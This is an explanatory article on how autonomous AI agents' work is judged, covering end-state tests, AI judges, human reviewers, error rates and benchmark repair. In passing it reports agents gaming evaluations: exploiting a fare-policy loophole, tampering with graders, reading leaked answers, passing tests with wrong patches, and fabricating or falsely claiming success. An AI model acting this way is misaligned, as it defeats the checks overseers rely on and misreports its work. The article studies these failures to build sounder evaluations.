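# How the success of autonomous AI agents is judged: tests, model judges, human reviewers and signals from use

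## What a verdict on an agent's work is, and how it can be wrong

An autonomous AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions with tools. It may search websites, edit files, run programs or change records in a company's database, in a few steps or several thousand. When it stops, someone or something has to decide whether it succeeded.

Four kinds of evaluator make that decision. A test is code that checks what the agent left behind. A judge is a second AI model that reads the task and the agent's work and gives a verdict. A reviewer is a person, usually an expert in the field. A signal from use is evidence of how people respond to the work in practice, such as a customer's rating, a repeat purchase, or a programmer's choice to merge the agent's code into a project and perhaps reverse it later. Different evaluators can reach different verdicts on the same work.

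### One rebooked flight, four verdicts

Suppose a passenger with a basic economy ticket asks an airline's AI agent to move the flight after a death in the family. The airline's policy forbids flight changes on basic economy tickets. The agent notices that the policy allows a change of cabin, and that passengers in the higher cabins may change their flights. So it sells the passenger an upgrade, moves the flight, and reports success.

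Anthropic saw its model Claude Opus 4.5 take this route in τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The original version, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), shows how a test would judge the case. It includes a small simulated airline with 300 flights, 2,000 reservations, a written policy and a language model that plays the passenger. Each task specifies the correct final database. The agent passes if the database it leaves matches exactly and its messages contain any figures the passenger needed. The correct response to the basic economy request is to refuse and leave the booking unchanged, so an agent that changes it would fail.

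A model judge would read the conversation next to the policy. If its rubric (a list of weighted criteria) covers only compliance with the written rules, it would probably pass the agent. If the rubric also covers the purpose of the rules, it probably would not. A reviewer from the airline's pricing department would see that the agent got around a fare restriction, while one from the service desk might think it served the passenger well. Signals from use can also conflict, since the passenger leaves five stars, but fare revenue may suffer some months later if enough passengers learn the trick.

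Anthropic has described the episode both ways. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, its guide for engineers, says the agent failed the evaluation as written but found a better solution for the user. The company's technical report on the model calls it a "policy-compliant path to an outcome the policy was designed to prevent". Both accounts give the same facts but differ on the intended success, meaning what the person who set the task wanted, as opposed to what the evaluator records. Here the passenger set part of the task and the airline set the rest, and they wanted different things, so improving the test would not settle which outcome was intended.

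The choice affects scores. When Anthropic corrected several task and grading problems in the airline section, including the loopholes, Opus 4.5's score rose from 70.1% to 87.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 70% on the uncorrected tasks, rose to only 77.4%.

### Outcome and process

A trajectory is the record of one attempt, including the agent's actions, what it observed and its final message. The end state is the condition of the files, databases, pages or accounts when the agent stops. The distinction matters because agents sometimes report success when they have failed. In Anthropic's example, an agent might say "Your flight has been booked" in the trajectory, but the end state depends on whether the reservation exists in the database.

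An evaluator can score an agent's outcome or its process. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) score every trajectory on both. The outcome score is 1 if the answer to "would a reasonable user consider the task done?" is yes, and 0 if it is no. The process score, from 0 to 1, is the points the agent earned on a rubric divided by the points available, leaving out criteria that turned out not to apply.

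The outcome and process scores can differ when the environment blocks the agent. An agent that finds the right flight but then meets a login page and has no password gets an outcome score of 0, and can still get a process score of 1. The outcome score can also be the higher of the two. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a matching database may be necessary but not sufficient for success, since the agent might have made the change without asking the passenger for the confirmation the policy requires. Unrequested extras are harder to judge. If the agent moves the flight and also buys travel insurance nobody wanted, Rosset and colleagues would almost always fail the outcome, but would lower the process score only in proportion to the harm.

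### A verdict comes out of a pipeline

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, argue that a score such as 55% is the output of a pipeline rather than an observation of the agent, and that faults enter at every stage. If the wording of the task is counted separately from the environment, there are five places to look for faults.

The task statement can omit something the evaluator requires. Some tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, called for a script without naming a location, but the tests checked one specific location. The environment can also make the task impossible. OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, included one that required the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery data. The record of the attempt can lack the decisive screenshot or tool response. For 5 of the 150 trajectories that Dong and colleagues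 examined, the surviving evidence was not enough to determine the correct verdict. Finally, the scoring rule can be too rigid. Anthropic found one that rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…".

The report can mislead even when every verdict it summarizes is correct. An agent that succeeds on 75% of its attempts has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries and a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. Benchmarks publish both kinds of figure, calling the first pass@k and the second pass^k.

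Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, sort such faults under two conditions. Task validity holds when an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity holds when the evaluator gives a pass if and only if the agent completed the task. The distinction is useful for repairs because a better scoring rule can't fix a flawed task.

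### Two error rates and what they do to a score

A pass-or-fail verdict can be wrong in only two ways. A false positive is a pass for work that does not meet the intended goal, and a false negative is a fail for work that does. The false-positive rate, *a*, is the share of bad work that passes, and the false-negative rate, *b*, is the share of good work that fails. Both rates depend on the definition of success. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, note that passing a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive if the goal includes valid reasoning, and correct if it does not.

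Let *t* be the true success rate. Good work contributes (1 − *b*) × *t* to the recorded passes and bad work contributes *a* × (1 − *t*). Adding these and collecting terms gives

recorded pass rate = *a* + *J* × *t*, where *J* = 1 − *a* − *b*.

Statisticians call *J* Youden's index. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) uses it to measure how well a checker distinguishes good work from bad. A perfect checker has a *J* of 1. When *J* is 0, the verdict carries no information about the work, as with a coin toss or a checker that passes everything. When *J* is below 0, bad work passes more often than good work.

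Suppose we grade 1,000 attempts by a strong agent and 1,000 by a weak one, using a test with *a* = 10% and *b* = 15%, so that *J* is 0.75.

| | Strong agent | Weak agent |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 60% | 10% |
| Good attempts that pass | 510 | 85 |
| Bad attempts that pass | 40 | 90 |
| Recorded pass rate | 55% | 17.5% |
| Share of passes that are real | 93% | 49% |

With these error rates, the test understates true success rates above 40% and overstates those below, so the strong agent looks worse than it is and the weak agent looks better. The gap between them shrinks from 50 points to 37.5. As the last row shows, a pass from the strong agent is nearly always correct, while a pass from the weak agent is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. The test is the same for both, but the weak agent produces much more bad work that the test can wrongly pass.

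If *a* and *b* are known, one can recover the true rate by subtracting *a* from the recorded rate and dividing by *J*. For the weak agent, this turns the recorded 17.5% back into the true 10%. Rogan and Gladen published the estimator in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for AI judges, whose pass rates researchers commonly report uncorrected. In practice, nobody knows *a* and *b* exactly, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) points out. They have to be estimated from a calibration set, a sample of work for which the right verdicts are available. Someone who put *a* at 5% instead of 10% would correct the weak agent's 17.5% to about 16%. The corrected figure also becomes less precise as evaluators get worse, because its variance scales as 1/*J*², according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026).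 Other things equal, a judge with a *J* of 0.25 gives a corrected figure with nine times the variance of one from a judge with a *J* of 0.75.

### When nobody has the right answer

The right verdicts in a calibration set usually come from people, and people disagree. Raw agreement is a poor measure of how much: two reviewers who each pass 95 trajectories in 100 at random will agree about 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance and divides by the most that could have remained:

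kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For example, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, manually reviewed the 50 airline tasks in the original benchmark and flagged 25 as flawed. A team at Amazon had separately flagged 24. Both teams flagged 20 of the same tasks and both cleared 21, so they agreed on 41 of the 50, or 82%. By chance, they would both flag 24% of tasks (0.50 × 0.48) and both clear 26% (0.50 × 0.52), for 50% agreement. Kappa is therefore (0.82 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.64.

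A kappa of 0.64 is respectable for this kind of work. When Rosset and colleagues had pairs of people label the same web-browsing trajectories for outcome, kappa between the people was 0.53 to 0.57, and their AI judge reached 0.58 against the human labels. But kappa measures only agreement, so two evaluators with the same blind spot will score well against each other even when both are wrong.

### Random and systematic errors

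The arithmetic so far treats *a* and *b* as fixed properties of the evaluator, which is safe when errors are random. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if, once we know whether the work is good or bad, nothing else about the task or the work affects the chance of a wrong verdict. A systematic error depends on some property of the work, such as its format, its length or a particular word in it. Gupta and Joshi cite an answer checker that accepts a number off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or larger.

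The airline test also had a systematic error. Some of its tasks are deliberately impossible, and the agent is supposed to recognize this and refuse. Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that returns empty responses. Because it left the database unchanged, which is the correct outcome for those tasks, it passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o, one of the leading models of 2024.

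When errors are systematic, *a* and *b* depend on both the evaluator and the agent, and they change when the agent's habits change. Suppose a test wrongly fails 15% of each agent's good work, but wrongly passes 10% of agent A's bad work and 20% of agent B's, because B writes in a style the test lets through. If A truly succeeds 30% of the time and B 25%, the recorded rates are 32.5% and 36.25%, so the worse agent leads. Correcting both with the error rates measured on A gives 30% and 35%, which still puts B ahead. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warns that a corrected comparison can have the wrong sign in this way.

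### What people do with verdicts

Verdicts are now a main part of training, which is when an agent's habits change most. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model makes several attempts at the same task and a verifier, meaning a test or judge whose verdict takes effect automatically, marks each one 1 or 0. The training program subtracts the group's average from each mark and, in the most common version, divides by the group's standard deviation. If two attempts in eight pass, each pass gets about +1.7 and each fail about −0.6, and the program makes the behaviour that earned positive scores more likely. If all eight get the same mark, the model learns nothing from them. According to Gupta and Joshi, the name RLVR comes from Tülu 3, a published training recipe, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 made the method popular. No step in the procedure checks whether a mark is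 correct, so the program reinforces a false positive just as it does a real success.

People use verdicts to train agents, to measure them, and to accept or reject particular pieces of work, and each use tolerates different errors. Measurement needs a correct average, so random errors do limited damage if someone has estimated their rates. Those rates can correct an average but not a single verdict, so a manager deciding whether to issue one refund or merge one change wants to know what share of passes are real. In the example above, that share was 93% or 49%, depending on who did the work. In training, the pattern of errors can matter more than their rate, because a model can learn to produce whatever triggers a false pass.

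People favour different kinds of evaluator for different reasons. Advocates of tests say that a check of the end state is cheap enough to run on every attempt, gives the same result each time, and isn't affected by how persuasively the agent describes its work. Advocates of model judges say that most tasks worth delegating have more acceptable outcomes than anyone can write into code, and that a capable model with a good rubric can recognise them in more attempts than any panel of people could review. Advocates of expert review say that practitioners set the standard for good work, so tests and model judges are substitutes that need regular checking against practitioners' verdicts. Advocates of signals from use say that work has succeeded when somebody keeps it, pays for it or builds on it, and that any earlier verdict is a prediction of whether that will happen.

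## The case for automated tests of the end state

People who favour tests want code to decide success wherever possible. Gupta and Joshi give the usual reasons for using tests in training: a programmed reward takes little compute, needs no human annotation, and is reputed to be hard to game. Yao and colleagues built τ-bench on similar reasoning. They prepared each task slowly and carefully once, so that a simple database comparison could replace "subjective and noisy human judgments" on every later attempt.

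Tests also tend to give the same verdict when rerun. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming tasks, three times each on correct, empty and deliberately damaged fixes. Verdicts changed between runs on 2 of 140 tasks. On another benchmark, they gave a model judge identical input twice, at the setting meant to remove randomness, and its verdict changed on 72 of 500 tasks. The gap is large, although this is not a controlled comparison because the tasks were different.

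When a test grades wrongly, people can read its code to find out why and correct the faulty line, which they can't do with a model judge. When the same team audited the grading code of Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, they found a program that compared five totals but never checked which customer each transaction belonged to. They proved the flaw by assigning every transaction to "unknown customer" and getting full marks.

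An agent's persuasive account of its work also can't affect the result of a test that checks only the end state, because the test doesn't use that account.

### Why checkable tasks come first

Some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but moments to verify. The AI researcher Jason Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) that AI will master such tasks first. If a program can check attempts at a task, developers can train a model on that task by reinforcement learning, and the faster and more accurate the check, the more the model learns. Wei's "verifier's law" is that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is.

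Wei names five properties that make a task verifiable: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely reflects the solution's quality, and solutions can be ranked rather than only passed or failed. Many tasks lack these properties. For example, proposing a diet of bison and broccoli is easy, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

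The evidence for the law is that most benchmarks so far have been easy to verify, and AI has solved them. But Wei also notes that a benchmark that was hard to verify would probably not have become popular. The evidence therefore includes few hard-to-check tasks for comparison, and it is stronger for the claim that AI solves checkable tasks quickly than for the claim that it solves other tasks slowly.

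Designers can also make a task easier to check by doing work in advance. An answer key makes a maths competition trivial to mark, and a thorough set of tests makes a program quick to check. For much of this work, SWE-bench relies on tests that programmers had already written.

### SWE-bench and its two sets of tests

On GitHub, where programmers develop much of the world's open-source software, an issue is typically a bug report or feature request, and a pull request is a proposed change to the code. To build *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran each pull request's tests before and after applying its fix, and dropped the task if no test went from failing to passing. They also dropped tasks whose tests called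 functions introduced by the fix, since someone solving the task would have no way to know the functions' names. That left 2,294 tasks.

The agent receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the new tests. Its answer is a patch, meaning a file of edits to the code. Grading then goes as follows:

1. Restore the project to its state before the fix and install it.
2. Add the hidden tests from the original pull request.
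3. Apply the agent's patch.
4. Run the tests and compare the results with two stored lists.

The first list holds the fail-to-pass tests, which failed before the original fix and passed after it. They check whether the agent solved the reported problem. The second list holds the pass-to-pass tests, which passed both before and after the fix. They check whether the agent broke anything that used to work. The agent succeeds only if every test on both lists passes, and a missing result counts as a failure.

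The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. The tests therefore check fairly broadly that the agent has not broken old behaviour, but often only one checks that it fixed the reported problem.

Building such tasks has become cheap. The automated pipeline in *SWE-Factory* (2025) turned 269 of 671 GitHub issues into working tasks at an average cost of $0.045 each.

### One return, from instruction to verdict

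Other benchmarks inspect the state the agent leaves behind instead of running what it built. τ-bench compares databases. According to Dong and colleagues, WebArena, a benchmark of web-browsing tasks, checks the agent's answer, the page address and the page's contents. OSWorld checks files and settings on a desktop computer, and WorkArena checks the state of workplace software.

In one of τ-bench's retail tasks, a language model plays a customer called Mei Davis, following an instruction that the agent never sees. Davis wants to return a water bottle, and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only the return or the exchange is possible, Davis wants whichever saves more money, and wants to know how much each would save.

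The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so the agent has to work out both amounts. The bottle cost $54.04 and the exchange would save $41.64, so the right action is to return the bottle.

When the conversation ends, the grading program computes two marks, each 0 or 1, and multiplies them. The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the target, which records a return of that bottle from that order and a refund to a particular credit card. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the strings "54.04" and "41.64".

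The agent can look up records in any order and phrase its messages as it likes. It fails if it makes the exchange instead, refunds a different payment method, or never mentions the $41.64. It still passes if it returns the bottle but gives the two amounts the wrong way round, because the program only checks that the strings appear.

### What the designer has to settle in advance

Test designers first decide which end states count as success. Many tasks have several acceptable endings, and Zhu and colleagues recommend in their checklist that designers include every state that success could produce. Yao and colleagues instead rewrote their instructions until only one ending was possible. If an instruction didn't name a payment method, for example, the simulated customer might choose a different one each time, which would change the final database. To find such gaps, they ran an agent built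 on GPT-4 Turbo more than 40 times on each retail task and examined the tasks where it rarely or never succeeded.

Designers also have to decide how much variation to permit in answers. The web benchmark *TimeWarp* (2026) uses rules similar to WebArena's, each of which requires an answer to match a string exactly, include it, exclude it, equal a number, or match a list. Zhu and colleagues warn that a loose rule, such as a search for the right phrase, can also accept the phrase's negation or an answer that lists every possibility. Dong and colleagues audited 23 WebArena failures and found that 5 were good answers rejected by strict rules. The trade-off need not be severe when the tasks suit the rules. On the trajectories collected for *TimeWarp*, the coded rules and a GPT-5.1 judge agreed 99.87% of the time.

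Automated tests of the end state can also catch side effects. Comparing the whole database catches any unwanted change, even one the designer didn't foresee, and SWE-bench's pass-to-pass tests do something similar for code. A test that checks only one file or page will miss damage elsewhere. ToolSandbox, a benchmark of tool use that *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) discusses alongside τ-bench, handles this with a list of milestones the agent must reach and a list of forbidden events.

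Finally, the designer has to keep the agent away from the answers and the grader. KernelBench, a benchmark of programs for graphics chips, left correct answers in the chip's memory, where the agent's program could read them. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports similar leaks in public training environments. One environment exposed the correct fix in the project's version history, and another returned the names of hidden tests in its feedback. The developers merged 305 fixes of various kinds across 114 environment repositories during a single training run. The grader also has to run where the agent can't alter it, since some agents tamper with graders.

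### Tests written by models

All this takes skilled labour, and most tasks that arise in real use come without a test. Zhang and colleagues built Veritas as an attempt to have a model write the tests. Veritas receives a task and the starting state of the environment, and writes a program that will later judge attempts. It works without a correct solution or any attempts, because none exist yet.

Veritas adds three things to an ordinary coding agent:

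- A statement of the evidence the test will receive. If the database can settle a question, the test must use it, and the agent's messages cannot overrule it.
- A library of 19,603 rules from finance, law, airlines and banking, for requirements that a task leaves unstated.
- Nine principles for writing tests. One is to make each check as loose as possible while still telling good work from bad.

One task shows the kind of mistake these additions are meant to prevent. The agent has to write a program that locates damage in a metal plate from ultrasonic signals, and the environment comes with a placeholder that always returns the centre of the plate. Without the additions, the coding agent wrote a test that the placeholder passed, because it ran the program on signals from a healthy plate and checked only that the result was a point on the plate. Veritas simulated damage at three known points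 and required a result within 3 cm of each, so the placeholder failed.

The team measured quality by comparing the generated tests' verdicts with the benchmarks' official ones, after removing tasks and attempts on which they had found the official verdict unreliable. They compared Veritas with seven ordinary harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions), all using the same model, GLM-5.2. The scores are Cohen's kappa, with a missing verdict counted as an error.

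| Benchmark | Tasks | Veritas | Best ordinary harness | Worst ordinary harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 58 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 33 | 0.47 | 0.39 | −0.04 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 39 | 0.55 | 0.47 | −0.20 |

Veritas came first on all four benchmarks, but its leads over the runner-up are small. The team ran each configuration once, and when they reran one of the ordinary harnesses on τ²-bench, its score changed by 0.08, as much as the largest lead in the table. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol in place of GLM-5.2, OpenAI's own harness did better than Veritas on the three benchmarks with usable results. The spread between the best and worst harnesses is much larger than either effect, so the instructions and tools around a model matter a lot.

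The writing principles mattered most on τ²-bench. Removing them cut Veritas's score there from 0.79 to 0.25, below the 0.56 scored by the plain coding agent it was built on. With more information but no advice on restraint, the model wrote more checks and rejected more good work. Even the full system was too strict on Terminal-Bench, where its tests accepted only 45% of the known correct solutions.

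The rule library also helped, but some of its airline rules came from other tasks in the same benchmark. In one case, such a rule gave the test-writer information that was missing from the task, namely that a silver member's free baggage depends on membership level. A company with no such library might see less benefit.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) gives a less favourable figure, which Gupta and Joshi cite in their survey. Rajan had a model write wrong patches that passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified tasks, then asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write extra tests that would catch them. Rajan ran each new test on the known correct fix before using it. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) rejected the correct fix. Some did so for mundane reasons, such as a wrong import path, and one asserted the opposite of a function's documented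 behaviour.

The 61.9% figure comes from first drafts by a 2025 model on 11 tasks, and the check that exposed the bad drafts also removed them. Some of the tests that passed the check still accepted the wrong patch as well as the correct fix. Rajan's later pipeline requires that a test, when run, accept the correct fix and reject the wrong patch. It produced such tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in a public set of training data.

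The important difference between the two projects is that Rajan had a correct solution to run each test against and Veritas did not. A developer who has a correct solution can let a model write many poor tests and keep the few that work. The main kind of bad test that models write is one that rejects good work, and developers can't reliably filter these out without a correct solution.

### What a good test leaves out, and the case for repair

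Even a correct verdict on the end state does not show how the agent reached it. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) lists efficiency and the quality of the interaction among the things a final-state check does not measure. A pass also does not show that people can use the work.

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) examined 84 recorded passes on Agents' Last Exam for other gaps. It checked whether the benchmark's grading code gave the same verdict when rerun, whether the agent had computed its answer rather than copied or invented it, whether its final report was true, and whether five repeat runs stayed in the same score band. Only 19 passes (23%) met all four conditions. On Terminal-Bench, 42% of 180 passes met them, and the rest fell short mainly because results varied between runs.

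Most of the passes could still be correct despite these figures, because a working program still works even if the agent would have failed to write it on another day. Instability matters more to someone deciding whether to rely on the agent again. Advocates of tests can also point out that code alone was enough to reject most of the passes that fell short.

More broadly, supporters of automated tests reply that people can repair tests and number the versions, as they do with other software. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues did this for Terminal-Bench 2.0 in *Benchmarks as Software* (2026). AI agents gathered bug reports and past trajectories, proposed repairs and reran the reference solutions, and human maintainers decided what to accept. Together they found problems in 28 of the 89 tasks. One task's test required the agent to leave a database file byte-for-byte unchanged, which the instructions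 didn't mention. Other tasks had broken since release because a software package or website had changed.

On the repaired version, 2.1, accuracy rose by more than 10 points for the agents that gained most, while the two weakest agents scored lower. The ranking of the 19 agents barely changed, with a correlation of 0.96 between versions and no agent moving more than three places. Comparing two agents on the same version was therefore fairly safe, but a higher score on the new version could reflect the repaired tests rather than a better agent. WebArena also has a revised successor, WebArena-Verified, with audited tasks and reference answers and version-controlled data, according to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026).

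Repairing a benchmark can take a lot of work, and one round may not be enough. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench, spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then had Claude Sonnet 5.5 attack 100 tasks from the new version, and it got wrong patches past the tests on 23 of them. For each of the 23, Rajan's pipeline produced another test that the correct fix passes and the wrong patch fails.

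## The case for AI models as judges

Repairing a test helps only if someone can define success in code. Advocates of model judges say nobody can do this for most valuable work, because too many different results would be acceptable. Coded rules can wrongly reject even short answers. In one WebArena task, the agent must name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The reply "The closest national park to Portland is Acadia National Park" fails because the rule accepts only the park's name. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) compared such rules with experts' labels in *AgentRewardBench* and found that the rules passed only 55.9% of the attempts that the experts counted as successful.

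Larger pieces of work can vary in many more ways. In *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) ask agents to build financial models from scratch and grade the workbooks against 129 criteria, of which 105 to 126 apply to any one task. Code checks 20 of the 129, including whether the final figures are right. The other 109 need judgment. They include whether the row labels are clear and whether a number has its unit nearby, which could be one cell away or three.

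People can make these judgments, but slowly. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *OSReward* that labelling 1,019 trajectories took about 800 hours of human work, with three people reading each one and two senior reviewers settling disagreements. The spreadsheet study alone produced about 2,000 workbooks with about 100 criteria each, which adds up to about 200,000 verdicts.

### What the judge gets to see

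Judges differ mainly in how much evidence they receive. In the simplest design, which comes from chatbot grading, the judge reads the task and the agent's final answer. That can work for a written summary but not for a booking, because the judge sees only the agent's account of what happened on the website.

Other judges read the whole trajectory. The judge in WebVoyager, a benchmark of web-browsing tasks, looks at the final answer and up to 30 screenshots. WebJudge, a later design, lists the key points of the task, rates every screenshot for relevance, and then reads the most relevant ones with the full list of actions. Selecting screenshots helps because a judge can miss an important one in a long record.

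A judge can also score each criterion in a rubric instead of giving one overall verdict. People can then see which requirements the judge marked as unmet, and can test the judge on one criterion at a time.

The most elaborate judges are agents themselves. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 155 tasks and 516 trajectories covering web search, files and databases, and office software. For the file, database and office tasks, it replays each attempt to restore the environment's end state, then lets the judge open the files or query the database. For search tasks, the judge can search the web.

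The judges were scored by F1, which combines the share of passed work that was actually good with the share of good work that passed (100 is perfect). With tools, GPT-5 mini's score rose from 59 to 72 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64 to 77. The choice of model still mattered, since Gemini 3 Pro scored 75 without tools, higher than GPT-5 mini with them. More turns of interaction with the environment helped, but more reasoning effort did not reliably help. Judging with tools requires an environment that someone can restore, which rules out many records of past work.

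### The Universal Verifier, step by step

Rosset and colleagues built their Universal Verifier at Microsoft to judge agents' work on web tasks. One task is to find the best men's face wash according to GQ or Men's Health and buy it on Amazon.

A model first writes a rubric for the task without seeing the agent's attempt. Here the criteria include identifying the face wash, finding it on Amazon, and taking the purchase as far as the agent is allowed to without the user's consent. In early versions, the model wrote the rubric and scored the attempt in a single call, and the criteria tended to fit whatever the agent had done.

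Each criterion must be independent of the others, so that an agent loses points only once for each mistake. For example, one agent had to find the net worth of the member of NSYNC or the Backstreet Boys with the longest surname. It lost points for picking Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, but kept the points for correctly reporting Timberlake's net worth. Some criteria are conditional. If the task is to buy organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if there are no organic ones, only one of the two purchases counts towards the score.

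The verifier then rates every screenshot for relevance to each criterion and keeps the few that score highest on each. In the face wash example, one screenshot scored 10 for identifying the product and 0 for everything else, while the last screenshot scored 10 for the purchase. A judge that looked only at the final screens would have missed the one that identified the product.

Next, it scores the rubric twice, once from the agent's text record and once with the screenshots. If the two scores differ, the screenshots take precedence. This catches some subtle fabrications. One agent reported that an image-captioning model improved a standard score by 6.2%, but the abstract the agent had opened gave 2.8%.

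The process score, unlike the outcome verdict, allows for login pages, CAPTCHAs, sold-out products and businesses that have closed. An agent loses process points for choosing the wrong product, giving up after one try or claiming success without evidence.

A separate pass looks for side effects, since nobody writing a rubric can foresee every unwanted action. One agent asked only to compare shipping options for a car part also put the part in the shopping cart. Finally, the verifier judges the outcome and diagnoses where the attempt went wrong. Checking a typical trajectory with 47 screenshots takes 65 model calls.

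### How well it matched people

Rosset and colleagues created CUAVerifierBench to test the verifier. It contains 246 trajectories from Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent. In-house experts labelled 140 of them and outside annotators labelled the other 106. On outcomes, the verifier's kappa with the human labels was 0.64 for the in-house set and 0.58 for the outside set. The table gives the error rates and Youden's *J*, which is calculated from them.

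| Judge and model | In-house: false positives | In-house: false negatives | In-house: *J* | Outside: false positives | Outside: false negatives | Outside: *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 0.31 | 60% | 12% | 0.28 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 0.46 | 28% | 18% | 0.54 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 0.45 | 40% | 12% | 0.48 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 0.36 | 26% | 29% | 0.45 |
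| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 0.67 | 8% | 31% | 0.61 |

The verifier rarely passes bad work, but it fails almost a third of good work. The outside figures are more reliable, because the team developed the verifier using the in-house set.

Rosset and colleagues attribute the Universal Verifier's advantage to its design rather than its model. The table only partly supports this. When WebVoyager's judge used the same model, its false positive rate on the in-house set fell from 45% to 10%, and its *J* on the outside set came within 0.07 of the Universal Verifier's. The remaining difference still matters to anyone who relies on a judge's passes. The published rates imply that about one in six attempts in the outside set succeeded, so roughly 63% of the Universal Verifier's passes would be correct, compared with 37% for WebVoyager's judge using the same model.

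The outside annotators labelled each attempt twice, before and after they saw the verifier's reasoning. Their agreement with the verifier, measured by kappa, rose from 0.39 to 0.63. Of the 34 outcome labels that changed, 31 went from success to failure. One annotator had trusted an agent that applied all the right filters to a search for the cheapest used Porsche 911, until they read in the verifier's reasoning that the same results included a cheaper car. The verifier found mistakes that people had missed, but people may also defer to a confident explanation, and the study can't separate the two effects.

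The team also tried to automate the design work. They gave Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, the verifier's code and design principles, but removed the 2,000 lines of prompts. It had to write new prompts and test them against the in-house labels. In about a day it reached a kappa of around 0.55, compared with about 0.7 for the human expert after 32 experiments over three weeks. The expert's largest gains came from general rules drawn from reading many trajectories, such as separating nitpicks from critical failures, while the agent mostly adjusted wording to fix individual cases. When the agent started from the expert's finished prompts, it improved on them, but the improvement is hard to measure because kappa varied from 0.64 to 0.71 between runs of identical prompts.

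### Earlier judges and harder cases

AgentRewardBench measured how accurate AI judges were in early 2025. Its 1,302 labelled trajectories came from four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working on five web benchmarks. Lù and colleagues tested 12 judges, and none had a precision (the share of runs marked as successful that really were) above 70%. The benchmarks' own rules had a precision of 83.8%. Judges tended to overstate how often agents succeeded, while the rules understated it.

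Precision depends on how often the agents succeed, so it can't be compared directly with the error rates in the table. The labels are also open to dispute. Rosset and colleagues rechecked 30 trajectories that AgentRewardBench experts had labelled successful, and judged 8 of them to be failures by their own guidelines.

Newer models have not solved the problem. The OSReward study tested 27 judges in 2026. On its 284 hardest trajectories, the best judge was right less than 70% of the time and the average was 52%, about the same as guessing at random. The human annotators had also disagreed on most of these trajectories, so the result reflects difficult cases more than ordinary ones. The leading judges did much better on the full set, but the most reliable were too expensive for the millions of verdicts that training can require. The team trained two smaller judges that were almost as reliable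 at a thirtieth to a sixtieth of the cost.

### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

Labelling whole trajectories is expensive, so a developer may prefer to test a judge by planting errors in good work. Poeltl and colleagues used both methods to test the GPT-5.6 Sol judge in their spreadsheet benchmark, MBABench-2.0. To plant errors, they took a correct workbook for each of the 109 criteria that need judgment and made two versions, one that clearly met the criterion and one with an unambiguous violation that was not trivial to spot. The judge graded each version three times. It missed the violation in 11 of 327 gradings (3.4%) and raised 1 false alarm in 327 gradings of the versions that met the criterion.

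Finance experts then graded 12 workbooks that agents had produced, which gave 1,152 verdicts to compare. The judge missed 11.1% of the violations in these workbooks and raised false alarms on 1.8% of the criteria they met. It missed real errors about three times as often as planted ones.

One possible reason is that a planted error is unambiguous by design, while an agent's workbook may partly meet a criterion, or meet it on one sheet but not another. Another is that the planted set has one violation of every criterion, whereas agents break some criteria far more often than others, and those may be harder to judge. The experts' sample is also small, with about 220 violations by the published rates. Planted errors are still a good way to find criteria that a judge can't apply at all, but they give a poor estimate of how many violations the judge will miss in practice.

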